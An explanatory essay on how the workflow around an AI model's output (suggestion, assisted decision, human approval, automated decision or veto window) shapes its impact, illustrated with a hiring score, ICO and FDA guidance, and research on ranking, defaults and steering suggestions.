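# AI suggestions, AI-assisted decisions, human approvals and automated decisions in product design

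## From an AI output to a decision: the four roles

The output of an AI model can play four roles in a decision. It can be a suggestion that the user may ignore, one input to a decision that a person makes, a proposal that takes effect only if a person approves it, or the decision itself. A bank's estimate of whether a borrower will repay can take any of these roles, and so can a coding assistant's proposed change to a program. The role depends on the workflow around the model, specifically who sees the output and what happens if nobody responds to it, so the role can change even if the model stays the same.

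Engineers have used scales to grade how work is divided between people and machines since at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank wrote about remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Researchers who study farm robots, data-analysis software and coding assistants still use similar scales.

### The decision path

Suppose an employer advertises a job as a warehouse shift manager and 400 people apply. Each applicant uploads a CV and answers some questions, and a model turns that material into a score between 0 and 100. The software then compares the score with a cut-off, sorts the applicants by it, or only shows it next to each name. Finally, the employer invites the applicant to an interview or turns them down. The decision path is the series of steps from the model's output to that invitation or rejection, including every person and rule involved. A decision point is a step on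 the path where the outcome for a particular applicant can still change.

An applicant who complains that "the AI rejected me" describes three events as one. A model produced a number, a person or a rule determined that the number meant rejection, and a mail server sent a letter. Producing an output, deciding and acting are separate steps, and a designer can automate any of them while leaving the others to people.

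Some AI outputs are closer to a decision than others. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of a decision aid for avoiding ship collisions, distinguishes aids that only diagnose a situation from aids that also advise what to do, and counts the advice as a higher degree of automation. A recruiting tool that displays "58" only diagnoses, whereas one that displays "do not invite" recommends a decision before the recruiter has opened the file.

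People always play some part in deciding by rule. If the software rejects everyone who scores below 60, somebody chose 60. But they chose it for all applicants at once, perhaps months earlier, and perhaps at the provider (the organisation that supplies the system) rather than at the deployer (the organisation that uses it, here the employer). "AI decides" is shorthand for this situation, in which somebody set the rule but nobody considered the individual applicant.

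### One score in four workflows

Take an applicant with a score of 58.

The score has the least influence when it is an AI suggestion, which is an output that the user may ignore and that has no effect unless the user acts. The score appears in a side panel that the recruiter can leave closed. She reads the applications in the order they arrived and picks the people she wants to meet. The hiring round continues even if she never opens the panel.

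An AI-assisted decision is one that a person reaches by their own judgement, with the AI output as one input. The recruiter makes such a decision when the employer prints the score on the assessment form, beside the CV and the covering letter, and asks her for a verdict with reasons. She might invite the applicant despite his score of 58 because he ran a night shift for six years. The difference between a suggestion and an AI-assisted decision can be small. A recruiter who glances at the side panel before every verdict is making AI-assisted decisions, whatever the designers intended.

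Human approval reverses the order of work. The AI first proposes an outcome or action, which takes effect only if a person approves it. The software applies the cut-off, puts the applicant on a rejection list and drafts the letter, but the letter isn't sent until the recruiter presses "confirm".

Without the button, the rejection letter goes out the same evening. This is an automated decision, meaning an outcome that takes effect without a person's judgement on the case. It is still automated if the applicant can complain and a manager can put him back on the list, because by then he has already received the rejection.

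A quick way to tell whether a workflow makes automated decisions is to ask whether an applicant would still get his letter on time if the recruiter were ill for a week and nobody covered for her. With a suggestion, an AI-assisted decision or an approval step, he would have to wait.

### The veto window

Some workflows include a veto window, a period in which a person may stop an automated decision before it takes effect. For example, the software lists the applicant for rejection and sends the letter after 48 hours unless the recruiter takes him off the list. On the screen, this can look just like an approval queue, with the same names and scores and the same recruiter in charge, but the letters go out even if she is ill that week and reviews none of them.

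A veto window belongs with automated decisions, not human approval, because the system goes ahead if nobody responds. In *Humanwashing*, a paper on the language of AI oversight, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) likewise ask designers to settle whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or only when it receives a positive instruction.

A veto window doesn't ensure that a person judges every rejection, because the workflow runs the same whether or not the recruiter opens the files. A conscientious recruiter who opens every file within the 48 hours does exercise more judgement than a colleague who clicks through an approval queue without reading, and for the applicants whose files she opened, a person did consider the case. But unless the software logs who opened which file, a rejection that she considered and let stand leaves the same record as one that went out while she was away.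 An employer that wants to claim human judgement for every rejection would have to show it case by case.

### Who decides and who acts

*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) sorts what 448 developers at Microsoft would let AI tools do in their work, using a scale adapted from one that the human-factors researchers Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995. The scale orders five levels by who decides and who acts. The right-hand column below shows where the four roles fall on this scale.

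| Level | Person | AI | Role of the AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. None | Decides, acts | – | None |
| 2. Decision support | Decides, acts | Suggests | AI suggestion or AI-assisted decision |
| *Action boundary* | | | |
| 3. Consensual | Decides, acts | Acts | Human approval |
| *Decision-making boundary* | | | |
| 4. Monitored | Can veto | Decides, acts | Automated decision with a chance to veto |
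| 5. Full automation | – | Decides, acts | Automated decision |

Level 2 covers two of the four roles because the scale measures only control. The recruiter has full control both when she ignores the side panel and when she weighs the score on her form. The two roles differ in what part the score plays in her reasoning.

At the action boundary, between levels 2 and 3, AI goes from advising to producing the work or carrying out the action. At the decision-making boundary, between levels 3 and 4, the person's sign-off becomes optional. This second boundary is more serious for the applicant, because beyond it he can lose the job without anyone having approved that outcome.

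The action boundary is also harder to locate. If the model drafts a rejection letter and the recruiter rewrites half of it before sending, it is unclear whether AI has acted. Choudhuri and colleagues found cases like this and gave them an intermediate label, for work that AI produces and a person then extends. The four roles classify the letter more simply, by what takes effect and when. The draft is a suggestion if the recruiter can discard it and decide afresh, but she is approving if the rejection is ready and needs only her click to take effect.

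Level 4 is broader than the veto window because, under the coding rules of Choudhuri and colleagues, being able to override the AI's action afterwards counts as a veto. This often makes sense in software, where a developer can undo a bad change. Once an applicant has read a rejection letter, however, the employer can apologise and reverse the outcome but can't stop the decision from taking effect, so a veto window in the strict sense closes before the letter is sent.

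The two published versions of level 3 don't quite agree either. In the 1995 original, the human concurs at the consensual level and the system decides and acts, according to a paper on automation in aviation by MITRE, an American research organisation. The 2026 adaptation assigns the decision to the person. The same confirm button fits both descriptions, so the layout of the workflow doesn't show which one applies. A recruiter decides if they read the file and could well say no, but only concurs if they go along with the list, because the cut-off has already made the decision.

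### Several roles in one product

Many products automate some stages of a task more than others, so a single level on one scale can't describe them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action) and gives each stage its own level of automation.

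Their levels, which Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reprint in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, run from 1 to 10. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before going ahead. From level 7 to level 9 it acts first. Afterwards, it always informs the person at level 7, but does so only on request at level 8 and only if its settings call for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts alone. The line between human approval and automated decision falls between levels 5 and 6.

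REsCUE, a tool for executive coaches, picks out unusual cues in the behaviour of the person being coached and shows them to the coach. In *Human-AI communication for human-human communication (2022)*, its developers place it on the model at level 10 for acquiring and analysing information and at level 1 for deciding and acting. The coach works out what a cue means and decides whether to ask another question. The reasoning for this split is that coaches interpret such cues well, while software does so unreliably.

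The ten levels are worded for decisions and actions, so applying the numbers to earlier stages calls for some caution. It isn't obvious, for example, what it would mean to gather information while "ignoring the human" (level 10). The systematic review *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* uses the ten levels only for the decision and action stages. For the earlier stages, the labels "all automatic", "partly automatic" and "by hand" give a designer most of the detail needed.

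The scoring tool's level of automation varies by stage. It collects CVs from the job portal and scores them without human help. It may then suggest one verdict per applicant (level 4) and leave the decision to the recruiter. Once she has decided, the mail system sends the letter without asking again. This step is fully automated, but it does not reduce her authority because she has already made the choice. Ziadeh and Knoche describe the same mixture in data-analysis software, where a program may automatically carry out a step the user chose and then only suggest what the result could mean.

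The AI's role can also differ between applicants in the same round, so no single role describes all of an employer's hiring. An employer might let the software automatically invite everyone who scores above 85, have the recruiter judge those in the middle, and put everyone below 40 in a queue for approval.

Sometimes an AI output takes on a role that nobody chose for it. Suppose the tool only ranks the 400 applicants and the recruiter is supposed to make every decision, but she has time to read only 50 files. Her decisions on those 50 are AI-assisted. The other 350 applicants receive a rejection when the vacancy closes, without anyone having considered them. By the definition above, those rejections are automated decisions, even though the product has no automatic-rejection feature.

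In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025) argue that designers often set out to support a person's decision and automate it without meaning to. In most tools that make recommendations, they say, the person starts from the system's output and works backwards to make sense of it, passively supervising an analysis they took no part in. The argument is conceptual and the paper reports no experiment, so it can't establish how often this happens. It does draw attention to a choice that the word "assisted" obscures, which is how much of the decision process to automate. A hiring tool could set out evidence for and against inviting an applicant without recommending either. That would automate part of the analysis and leave the decision entirely to the recruiter. A "do not invite" label would automate the selection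 of a decision as well, leaving the recruiter to check it.

Choudhuri and colleagues considered the four-stage model but chose the single scale because one level per task lets them compare very different tasks, from writing tests to mentoring. That trade-off is sensible for a survey, but a team describing one product loses more, because the single number doesn't show the stage at which the person stops being involved.

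### What "human in the loop" leaves open

All of this is usually called "human in the loop". Wilson and colleagues cite a typical definition, keeping human input in the process "at some level", and call it practically meaningless. It covers both a recruiter who spends ten minutes on a file and one who approves the whole rejection list in a morning.

The phrase "in the loop" is confusing partly because it has two sources. In robotics, the loop is a physical circuit in which sensors send readings to a controller and the controller sends instructions to the motors. A human operator in that loop can steer. In an office, people in the loop are kept informed by email, usually with the expectation that they won't need to do anything. A company can therefore copy its recruiter into a weekly summary of automatic rejections and truthfully report that she is in the loop. The variant "human on the loop"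 is a little less misleading, since it usually means that a person can intervene but doesn't have to, as in a veto window.

Wilson and colleagues accept that a loop exists in one other sense, interactive machine learning, where people correct a model's outputs and the corrections go back into its training. A provider could collect such corrections from recruiters every month while its customers' software rejects applicants with no one overseeing it. The corrections improve later scores but don't help the applicant who scored 58 today.

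Wilson and colleagues want designers to state instead who takes part, at what position, what they can see, when they can step in, and whether stepping in changes anything. The names of the four roles convey some of this. "Human approval", unlike "human in the loop", makes clear that nothing happens until a person says yes. But that person may still rubber-stamp the AI output, which means confirming it without considering whether it is right. For example, a recruiter can approve 350 rejections by selecting all the names and pressing "confirm" once.

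## Why the same output can be harmless in one workflow and high-impact in another

An AI output is high-impact when it has a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, for example on their work, credit, housing, health care or income. Whether it has such an effect depends heavily on what happens after the model produces it. A recruiter who confirms 350 rejections based on AI scores with one click passes every error in the scores on to the applicants. Nobody would lose an interview over the same errors if the scores sat unread in a side panel.

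### Seven features that set the impact

These features of a workflow determine how many errors get through and how much harm they do:

- What happens if nobody acts. Either the rejection goes out by itself or the application waits for someone.
- What share of cases a person opens. Nobody can correct a score by reading a file that stays closed.
- How often that person corrects an error. A tired recruiter with 300 files still to read may notice very little.
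- How serious the outcome is. A wrongly low score can cost someone a job. If the employer used the score only to choose which of two interviewers meets the applicant, the error would hardly matter.
- Whether anyone can reverse the outcome. The employer can put a rejected applicant back on the list, but only until it has filled the post.
- How many people the outcome reaches. A careless recruiter misjudges the files on her own desk, whereas a badly chosen cut-off applies to all 400 applicants, and a provider may sell the same model to dozens of employers.
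- Whether those people can find out and object. An applicant can't contest a score that he has never heard of.

It also matters whether the score is too high or too low. If the model scores a weak applicant at 90, the employer interviews him, probably notices the error, and has wasted an hour. If it scores a strong applicant at 40 and the software rejects her, nobody at the company meets her, so nobody finds out that the score was wrong.

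### Twenty wrong scores in four workflows

A small calculation shows how much the workflow can change. All its numbers are invented. Suppose the model wrongly puts 20 qualified applicants below the cut-off. Let *o* be the share of low-scored files that a person opens, and *c* the chance that the reader corrects the error in a wrongly scored file. A wrongly scored applicant is safe only if someone opens the file and also corrects the error, which happens with probability *o* × *c*. On average, then:

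wrongful rejections = 20 × (1 − *o* × *c*)

| Workflow | *o* | *c* | Wrongful rejections caused by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects everyone below the cut-off | 0 | – | 20 |
| Manager opens 5% of low-scored files, then confirms the list | 0.05 | 0.5 | 19.5 |
| Recruiter reads every file with the score beside it | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Score only orders the queue; recruiter reads every file without seeing it | – | – | 0 |

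The second workflow includes a human click, but its results are almost the same as the first's. In each hiring round, the manager opens on average one of the 20 wrongly scored files and has an even chance of spotting the problem, so she saves an average of one applicant every two rounds.

Training the manager would hardly help. Even if she corrected every error she saw, 19 qualified applicants would still be rejected because she never sees their files. A recruiter who opens every file but mostly rubber-stamps the results, correcting one error in twenty, also leaves 19 wrongful rejections, though her activity log would look far more diligent than the manager's.

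*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator. It rejects ad hoc spot checks because the decisions that are never checked lack meaningful human involvement. Such involvement requires a person who considers the case and has the information, competence and authority to change the outcome before it applies. The ICO found that many employers called their hiring tools decision support when this involvement was often missing, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington.

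An employer might settle for having the manager read only 5% of the files below the cut-off because it saves time. If 350 applicants fall below the cut-off and each file takes ten minutes, reading them all takes about 58 hours, while reading 5% takes about three.

The zero in the last row holds only if the recruiter reaches the end of the queue before she fills the interview slots and can't guess the scores. If she knows the software lists the highest scores first, the 300th file's position gives her a fairly strong hint about its score.

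### What the formula leaves out

Both *o* and *c* depend on the design, so a team can't look them up as if they were properties of its staff. A large red score above the CV would probably lower *c* through automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. A target of 50 files an hour would probably also lower *c*.

The formula also depends on the opened files being a fair sample of the low-scored ones. Suppose the manager spends her three hours on the files just below the cut-off, and 8 of the 20 errors are among them. For wrongly scored applicants, *o* is then 0.4, and the wrongful rejections drop to 16 with no extra reading. But if the errors come from a program that couldn't read certain CVs and gave them a score of zero, she might catch none of them by reading the files just below the cut-off.

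Reviewers also introduce errors. Suppose another 30 qualified applicants scored above the cut-off, and the recruiter wrongly rejects one in five qualified applicants when there is no low score to sway her. In the third workflow, she adds six wrongful rejections to the ten she failed to correct, for a total of 16. In the fourth, she judges all 50 qualified applicants without the score and wrongly rejects ten, none of them because of the score. If she wrongly rejected one in three, the third workflow would produce 20 wrongful rejections, as many as automatic rejection.

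Finally, the formula counts every rejection equally. An applicant with two other offers loses little, while one who has been out of work for a year may lose a lot. An average of ten wrongful rejections doesn't show which applicants they affect.

### A frozen bank account

In an example from the ICO's draft guidance, an automated decision freezes someone's bank account because of possible fraud. The ICO writes that this *can* be a significant decision, meaning one with a legal or similarly significant effect, because it affects the person's finances and may have knock-on effects elsewhere. Inside Privacy takes the example to mean that a freeze is significant for some people and not for others.

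If a bank freezes an account because of a false fraud alarm, a customer with savings and a second account might lose an afternoon on the phone to the bank. A customer whose wages go into the frozen account and whose rent is due from it on Friday could end up in arrears, even though the model, fraud score and rule are the same. If the bank instead used the score to send a text message asking the customer to confirm the payment, a false alarm would be a minor nuisance for both.

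A bank can't always tell in advance which customers a freeze would hurt. The ICO therefore advises organisations to apply the legal safeguards to all such decisions unless they are confident they can identify who would be significantly affected. For a product team, this means designing for the customers a freeze would hurt most, even if most freezes are harmless.

Context can also raise the stakes of a recommendation. The ICO does not usually consider the effect of a video service's suggestions significant, even though no person reviews them. It considers a significant effect likely when an online game profiles children as they play and offers each child personalised advantages to keep them playing. Both systems personalise what a user sees, but the game exploits children's habits to extend their playing time.

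In another ICO example, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO finds no meaningful human involvement there. In terms of the hiring formula, *o* is only the share of customers who complain, and people who don't know that software made the decision are unlikely to complain.

These examples come from a draft, so the wording may change. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May 2026. In November its successor, the Information Commission, said in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, that its guidance on AI and automated decisions was still forthcoming.

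### When medical software counts as a device

In US medical regulation, parts of the workflow help determine whether software counts as a medical device. If it does, the maker may need clearance or approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. A 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians make decisions about patients. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026).

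Software has to meet four criteria to be exempt:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as lab results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional with recommendations and doesn't direct their judgement.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

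The intended user matters under the third criterion. Software that lists suitable cholesterol-lowering drugs for a doctor to consider can be exempt. If the maker offers the same list to patients, the software is a device, because the exemption does not cover recommendations to patients or caregivers (FDA guidance, as transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026). The FDA may still decide not to enforce the device rules for some patient software under other policies. One reason to treat the two groups differently, given in National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*, is that a clinician may be better placed to recognise a questionable answer and compare it with other information, while a patient may rely on it more.

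Time pressure matters under the fourth criterion. FDA staff compared pairs of tools at a March 2026 public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. One tool predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It fails the third criterion because it gives a single output, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. A tool with the same functionality that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains under FDA oversight because the clinician wouldn't have enough time to consider the basis of the prediction. The FDA makes the same distinction between tools that recommend a care pathway for chronic low back pain and those that recommend one for acute back pain after an injury.

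The pairs don't isolate time pressure perfectly, because predicting a heart attack tomorrow is a different task from predicting one some day and would probably need a different model. It also isn't clear how far ahead a tool must look to escape review, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. FDA staff added that some predictions of harm within 24 hours could still escape review, and that use in intensive care doesn't by itself settle whether a tool needs review, which depends on how long the clinician has to decide.

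Developers can influence the remaining factor, whether a doctor can check a recommendation, through the interface and labelling. The FDA recommends explaining in plain language how the algorithm was developed and validated, including the data used, so that doctors can judge whether those data resemble their patients. It also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected inputs. Software built on a large language model can also qualify if doctors can independently review its recommendations.

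A review may not happen even when it is possible. A doctor can accept a recommendation without reading the full explanation on her screen. The fourth criterion therefore protects the conditions for a high *c* without measuring *c*. The FDA notes that developers may need usability tests to see whether their design works, but it makes no specific recommendations for those tests.

Legal status also does not measure harm directly. In 2022 the FDA regarded a risk score for a specific disease as a diagnostic output that made the software a device. Under its 2026 guidance, the agency no longer actively oversees many such scores. A score could therefore move out of active oversight without any change to its code, users or error rate. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome parts of the revision but warn that inadequately validated risk scores may endanger patients.

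The FDA is considering a more explicit version of the same idea for medical devices that use generative AI. A discussion paper of August 2026 would grade these devices by their autonomy and by the harm that a wrong output could cause, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). A health risk score would sit at the informational end, and software that prescribes medication by itself at the autonomous end. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no rules yet.

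### Faults that follow the model

The formula partly supports the view that risk lies mainly in the model, which in this case scores 20 qualified people too low. If a better model made 10 such errors instead, wrongful rejections would halve in each of the first three workflows. Adding the manager who opens 5% of the files prevents half a wrongful rejection on average.

The FDA, too, treats some risks as independent of the workflow. Software that summarises a radiologist's written findings can fall outside the agency's active oversight. If the software also analyses the image to produce those findings, it is a device, even if the radiologist carefully reviews the result.

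Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, quote a harsher form of the objection from a 2022 article by Green. He argues that people are unable to provide the oversight that policies expect of them, so the policies legitimize governments' use of faulty algorithms without fixing the faults. The second hiring workflow has this weakness, because the employer can claim that a manager reviews low scores while the 20 errors remain. Kandikatla and Radeljić still want to match the form of human oversight to the risk of the system. But they first classify each use by its potential impact on people, so their risk rating depends on more than the model.

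Bias in a model's scores can persist even when a person reviews them. Suppose 15 of the 20 wrongly scored applicants took a career break to look after children, and the model lowered their scores because of it. With automatic rejection, all 15 are rejected. A recruiter who reads every file and corrects half of the errors cuts the total to ten, but seven or eight of those ten will still be people who took a career break. If she also dislikes gaps in a CV, their share will be higher. In the queue workflow, their files are read last, which harms them only if she runs out of time. Reviewers may not notice the pattern because they judge one file at a time and it shows up across hundreds.

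Other faults in the model can also cause harm even when a person makes the decisions. A summary that leaves out an applicant's last job can mislead a recruiter who reads it instead of the CV, even if she makes every decision herself. A tool that leaks applicants' personal data harms them no matter who decides on the interviews.

Yet some faults cause harm in one workflow and have no effect in another. Suppose an update lowers every applicant's score by ten points. If the software rejects anyone who scores below 60, it now rejects everyone who used to score between 60 and 69. If it only ranks the applicants, the order stays the same and nobody is worse off. An accuracy test of the model alone would show the same ten-point error in both cases.

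## AI suggestions and how they steer choices

An AI suggestion takes effect only if the user acts, but it can influence what she does. Software can leave out options, put them in a particular order, fill in a default, word a draft in a particular way, or repeat a prompt until the user accepts it. She can still choose differently in each case, but how much she has to notice and how much work she has to do vary.

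### Leaving options out

People who are free to reject an AI's suggestions still can't consider options they don't know it left out. If the hiring tool shows the recruiter "your 10 best matches" out of 50 applicants, she can turn down all ten without learning anything about the other 40. On the ten-level scale of Parasuraman and colleagues, narrowing the options this way is a higher level of automation than showing all of them.

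Some software leaves applicants off a recruiter's list by applying a fixed rule. Employers often begin an application form with yes/no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. The ICO's *Key findings* on automated recruitment do not count the outcome of these questions as a decision, because the software applies a static rule without evaluating anyone. A model that hides "weak matches" does evaluate people, but the recruiter sees a shorter list in both cases.

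*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, advises against hiding constraints such as location or salary in an opaque score. The software should show which filters are on, where they came from and how to override them. For example, a line such as "14 applicants hidden: no forklift licence" would let the recruiter look at those 14.

### Ranking 50 applicants

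Ranking applicants can have much the same effect as hiding some of them, even though everyone stays on the list. Suppose the tool ranks 50 applicants, and the recruiter opens the first ten files and invites four people. When the vacancy closes, the software rejects the six people the recruiter turned down and the 40 nobody considered.

The ranking was a suggestion when it appeared, because the recruiter could have started anywhere in the list. For the applicant in 11th place, it became a decision when the last chance to open his file passed. If the recruiter was free to go back to the list, that happened when the vacancy closed. If the employer had told her to read only the top ten, it happened as soon as the software computed the ranking. Either way, nobody judged him unsuitable, and he may have scored only one point less than the applicant in tenth place.

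The effect of the order also depends on how the recruiter searches. Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023) distinguish a screener who selects the best *k* candidates from one who takes the first *k* who are good enough. A recruiter looking for the best four has to read all 50 files, so the order affects her choice mainly because she gets tired as she reads. A recruiter looking for four good ones can stop when she finds the fourth. If 20 of the 50 are good enough, that takes about ten files on average, even in random order. The other 16 suitable applicants are not chosen because their files came later.

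A ranking by predicted fit evaluates all 50 applicants, including the 40 whose files stay closed. Those 40 files would also stay closed if the recruiter read the first ten to arrive, and a decent ranking should put more suitable people in the top ten than arrival order would, but arrival order doesn't assess anyone. In its draft guidance, the ICO makes a similar distinction between applying a rule that a person set, such as accepting only certain payment cards, and making a decision, which involves evaluating or analysing personal information. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* also counts whether to shortlist someone as a recruitment decision.

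Employers generally told the ICO that hiring managers reviewed candidates' scores and picked candidates by hand, but the regulator frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review lower-scoring candidates, according to its *Meaningful human involvement*. The evidence comes from over 30 employers who volunteered to talk to the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026, according to *Recruitment rewired*, so it can't show how common this problem is across the economy.

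### How much position matters

People choose options near the top of a list more often, partly because of the position itself and partly because a good ranking puts better options there. Only randomising the order can separate these two effects. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes how a marketplace for hiring professionals randomised its search results and found a large position bias, steepest in the first few places. The bias was still much smaller than the company had estimated from non-randomised data.

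*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), a field experiment on a platform for short-term work, found that users were about 10 percentage points less likely to mark a recommendation as a favourite at position 16 than at position 1. The experiment varied which recommendations appeared but didn't randomise their order, so some of the drop may come from better recommendations at the top.

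Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, asked crowdworkers to shortlist one or three candidates from lists of 10 or 20 invented profiles, and interviewed 12 professional recruiters. Giving European and non-European candidates balanced visibility in the ranking didn't necessarily produce a balanced shortlist. The task, the interface and the recruiters' assumptions also affected who was shortlisted. The paper cites earlier research in which recruiters looked further down ranked lists than web users do, so figures from web search may overstate the effect of rank in hiring.

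Letting an AI model read the list may reduce position bias, depending on the model. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people showed more position bias than most of the models when the order was random. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that models recommended the fifth hotel in a list 3.7 percentage points less often than the first, averaged across models. For Google's older gemini-2.0-flash, the advantage of first place was about 26 points.

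The herding paper warns that when options are ranked by popularity, even a slight preference for those at the top could make a group of AI agents converge on whatever happened to be there early on. A hiring tool that moved applicants up the list whenever a recruiter opened their files would create a similar risk.

### Defaults and the effort of changing them

A default stands unless the user changes it. For example, an assessment form might open with "reject" already selected. Some of the closest recent evidence comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a study that had 2,784 people check emissions figures from company reports. On each screen, participants saw a table and a figure attributed to an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some. They randomly assigned participants either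 to reject wrong figures with a click or to reject them and type in the correct ones.

Participants who had to type made fewer corrections. They left more wrong figures uncorrected, but they also changed fewer right ones. Overall accuracy was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. According to the paper's abstract, the extra work made people accept more errors, but according to its results section, this tendency was weak. Because no group started with an empty field, the experiment can show how the effort of changing an AI's answer affects people, but not how strongly the answer itself influences them.

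Four of the seven figures that counted towards accuracy were wrong, far more than most employers would tolerate in a product. With a more accurate AI, reviewers would have fewer errors to miss and more correct figures to change wrongly, so making figures slightly harder to change might even improve overall accuracy. It would still make each remaining error harder to fix, which matters if that error keeps someone from getting an interview.

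The kind of error made a much bigger difference. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors they could recognize only by understanding the rules for the task. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. A recruiter checking a pre-filled assessment might similarly spot a wrong date but miss that the assessment was based on a wrong reading of what the job requires.

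### Wording that changes the writer's mind

Writers can easily ignore autocomplete suggestions. In the interface used for *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), up to ten words appear in light grey after the cursor, and the writer either presses Tab to accept them or keeps typing.

Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his team tested how AI suggestions affect opinions in two experiments published in March 2026. Over 2,500 participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote without help, while others received suggestions that the team had biased towards one answer. Participants then rated their view from 1 to 5. Those who had seen the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social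 issues*.

The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Participants chose whether to accept them, so this group may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the result suggests that ignored suggestions can still influence people. Roughly three-quarters of those who received AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and a disclaimer about possible mistakes didn't prevent the shift. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which most participants also didn't notice the bias.

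*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. The suggestion arrives while the writer is still working out what to say, and anchors her thinking to one framing. She then rewrites it in her own tone and adds her own experiences, so the framing becomes part of her reasoning. The paper does not claim to prove cause and effect. Its assistant was also deliberately opinionated, so the findings apply less clearly to neutral suggestions.

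Suppose the recruiter starts a comment on an applicant and the tool suggests "lacks leadership experience". She deletes the phrase but may still judge the next five applicants on leadership, which she hadn't planned to do. The study of AI framed as having values found that the framing reduced reliance on the AI. But relying less on the AI's text may not be enough if just reading it changes what she looks for.

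AI-written descriptions of people can also steer choices. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose traits for men and women, with and without short character descriptions by GPT-3.5. Stereotypical descriptions made the choices more stereotypical, and descriptions that challenged the stereotype reversed the pattern. The effect was large (partial eta squared of 0.60) and matched what the researchers had found with unexplained recommendations.

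### Repeating a prompt

When a tool shows the prompt "Turn on automatic rejection?" after every hiring round, a refusal lasts only until the next prompt, but an acceptance can last for years. If an employer has a 10% chance of agreeing each time, the chance of at least one acceptance in ten rounds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This calculation assumes that earlier refusals don't affect later answers, whereas a real employer might get irritated and become less likely to agree, or give up and agree.

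There is little direct evidence on repeated prompts. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* studies a related form of repetition, in which people see similarly biased content on several platforms. On its imitation of X, for example, an alert near the top of a feed of 30 posts carried a negative story about one of two candidates. Seeing different messages with the same slant may affect people quite differently from repeatedly dismissing the same prompt.

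### What a summary leaves out

A summary can decide a case even if it contains no recommendation. For example, the tool might condense the CV of the applicant who scored 58 to "four years in retail, two short career breaks, no logistics qualification". The summary is accurate, but it omits the six years he spent running a night shift, which might have led the recruiter to invite him. She could catch a false statement by comparing it with the CV, but nothing in the summary would prompt her to look for a missing fact.

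This makes summaries riskier than their minor role suggests, even though some laws exempt summarising and other preparatory tasks from certain duties. It also means that checking a summary for factual accuracy isn't enough. Someone has to read the full file, list the facts that could change the outcome, and see which of them the summary includes.

*Better Together* (2025) provides the best evidence in favour of AI reports in hiring. Recruiters who saw an "AI Interview Report" shortlisted candidates who were substantially more likely to pass a final blind interview than candidates chosen from CVs alone. Among finalists below the maximum score for their role, 62% of those chosen with the report had at least mid-level ratings on all three technical skills, compared with 32% of those chosen from CVs. Those chosen with the report had CV scores about six points lower on average, so the report helped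 recruiters find people whose CVs understated their skills.

The result is impressive, but the report drew on an AI interview, so it gave recruiters information that the CVs lacked. The result shows less about summaries that replace a document the recruiter would otherwise have read. A model may also prioritize different information than the recruiter would. The review of recruiting systems cites a comparison of GPT-4's and recruiters' ratings of real CVs, which found limited agreement.

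### When suggestions work well

Someone writing an email can ignore a suggested phrase, shown in grey, by typing on, or delete it after accepting it. They also know better than anyone whether the sentence expresses what they mean. Suggestions are useful under these conditions, and a wrong one wastes only a second or two. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of over a hundred studies, which found that combining people with AI brought gains in creative tasks but losses in decision-making.

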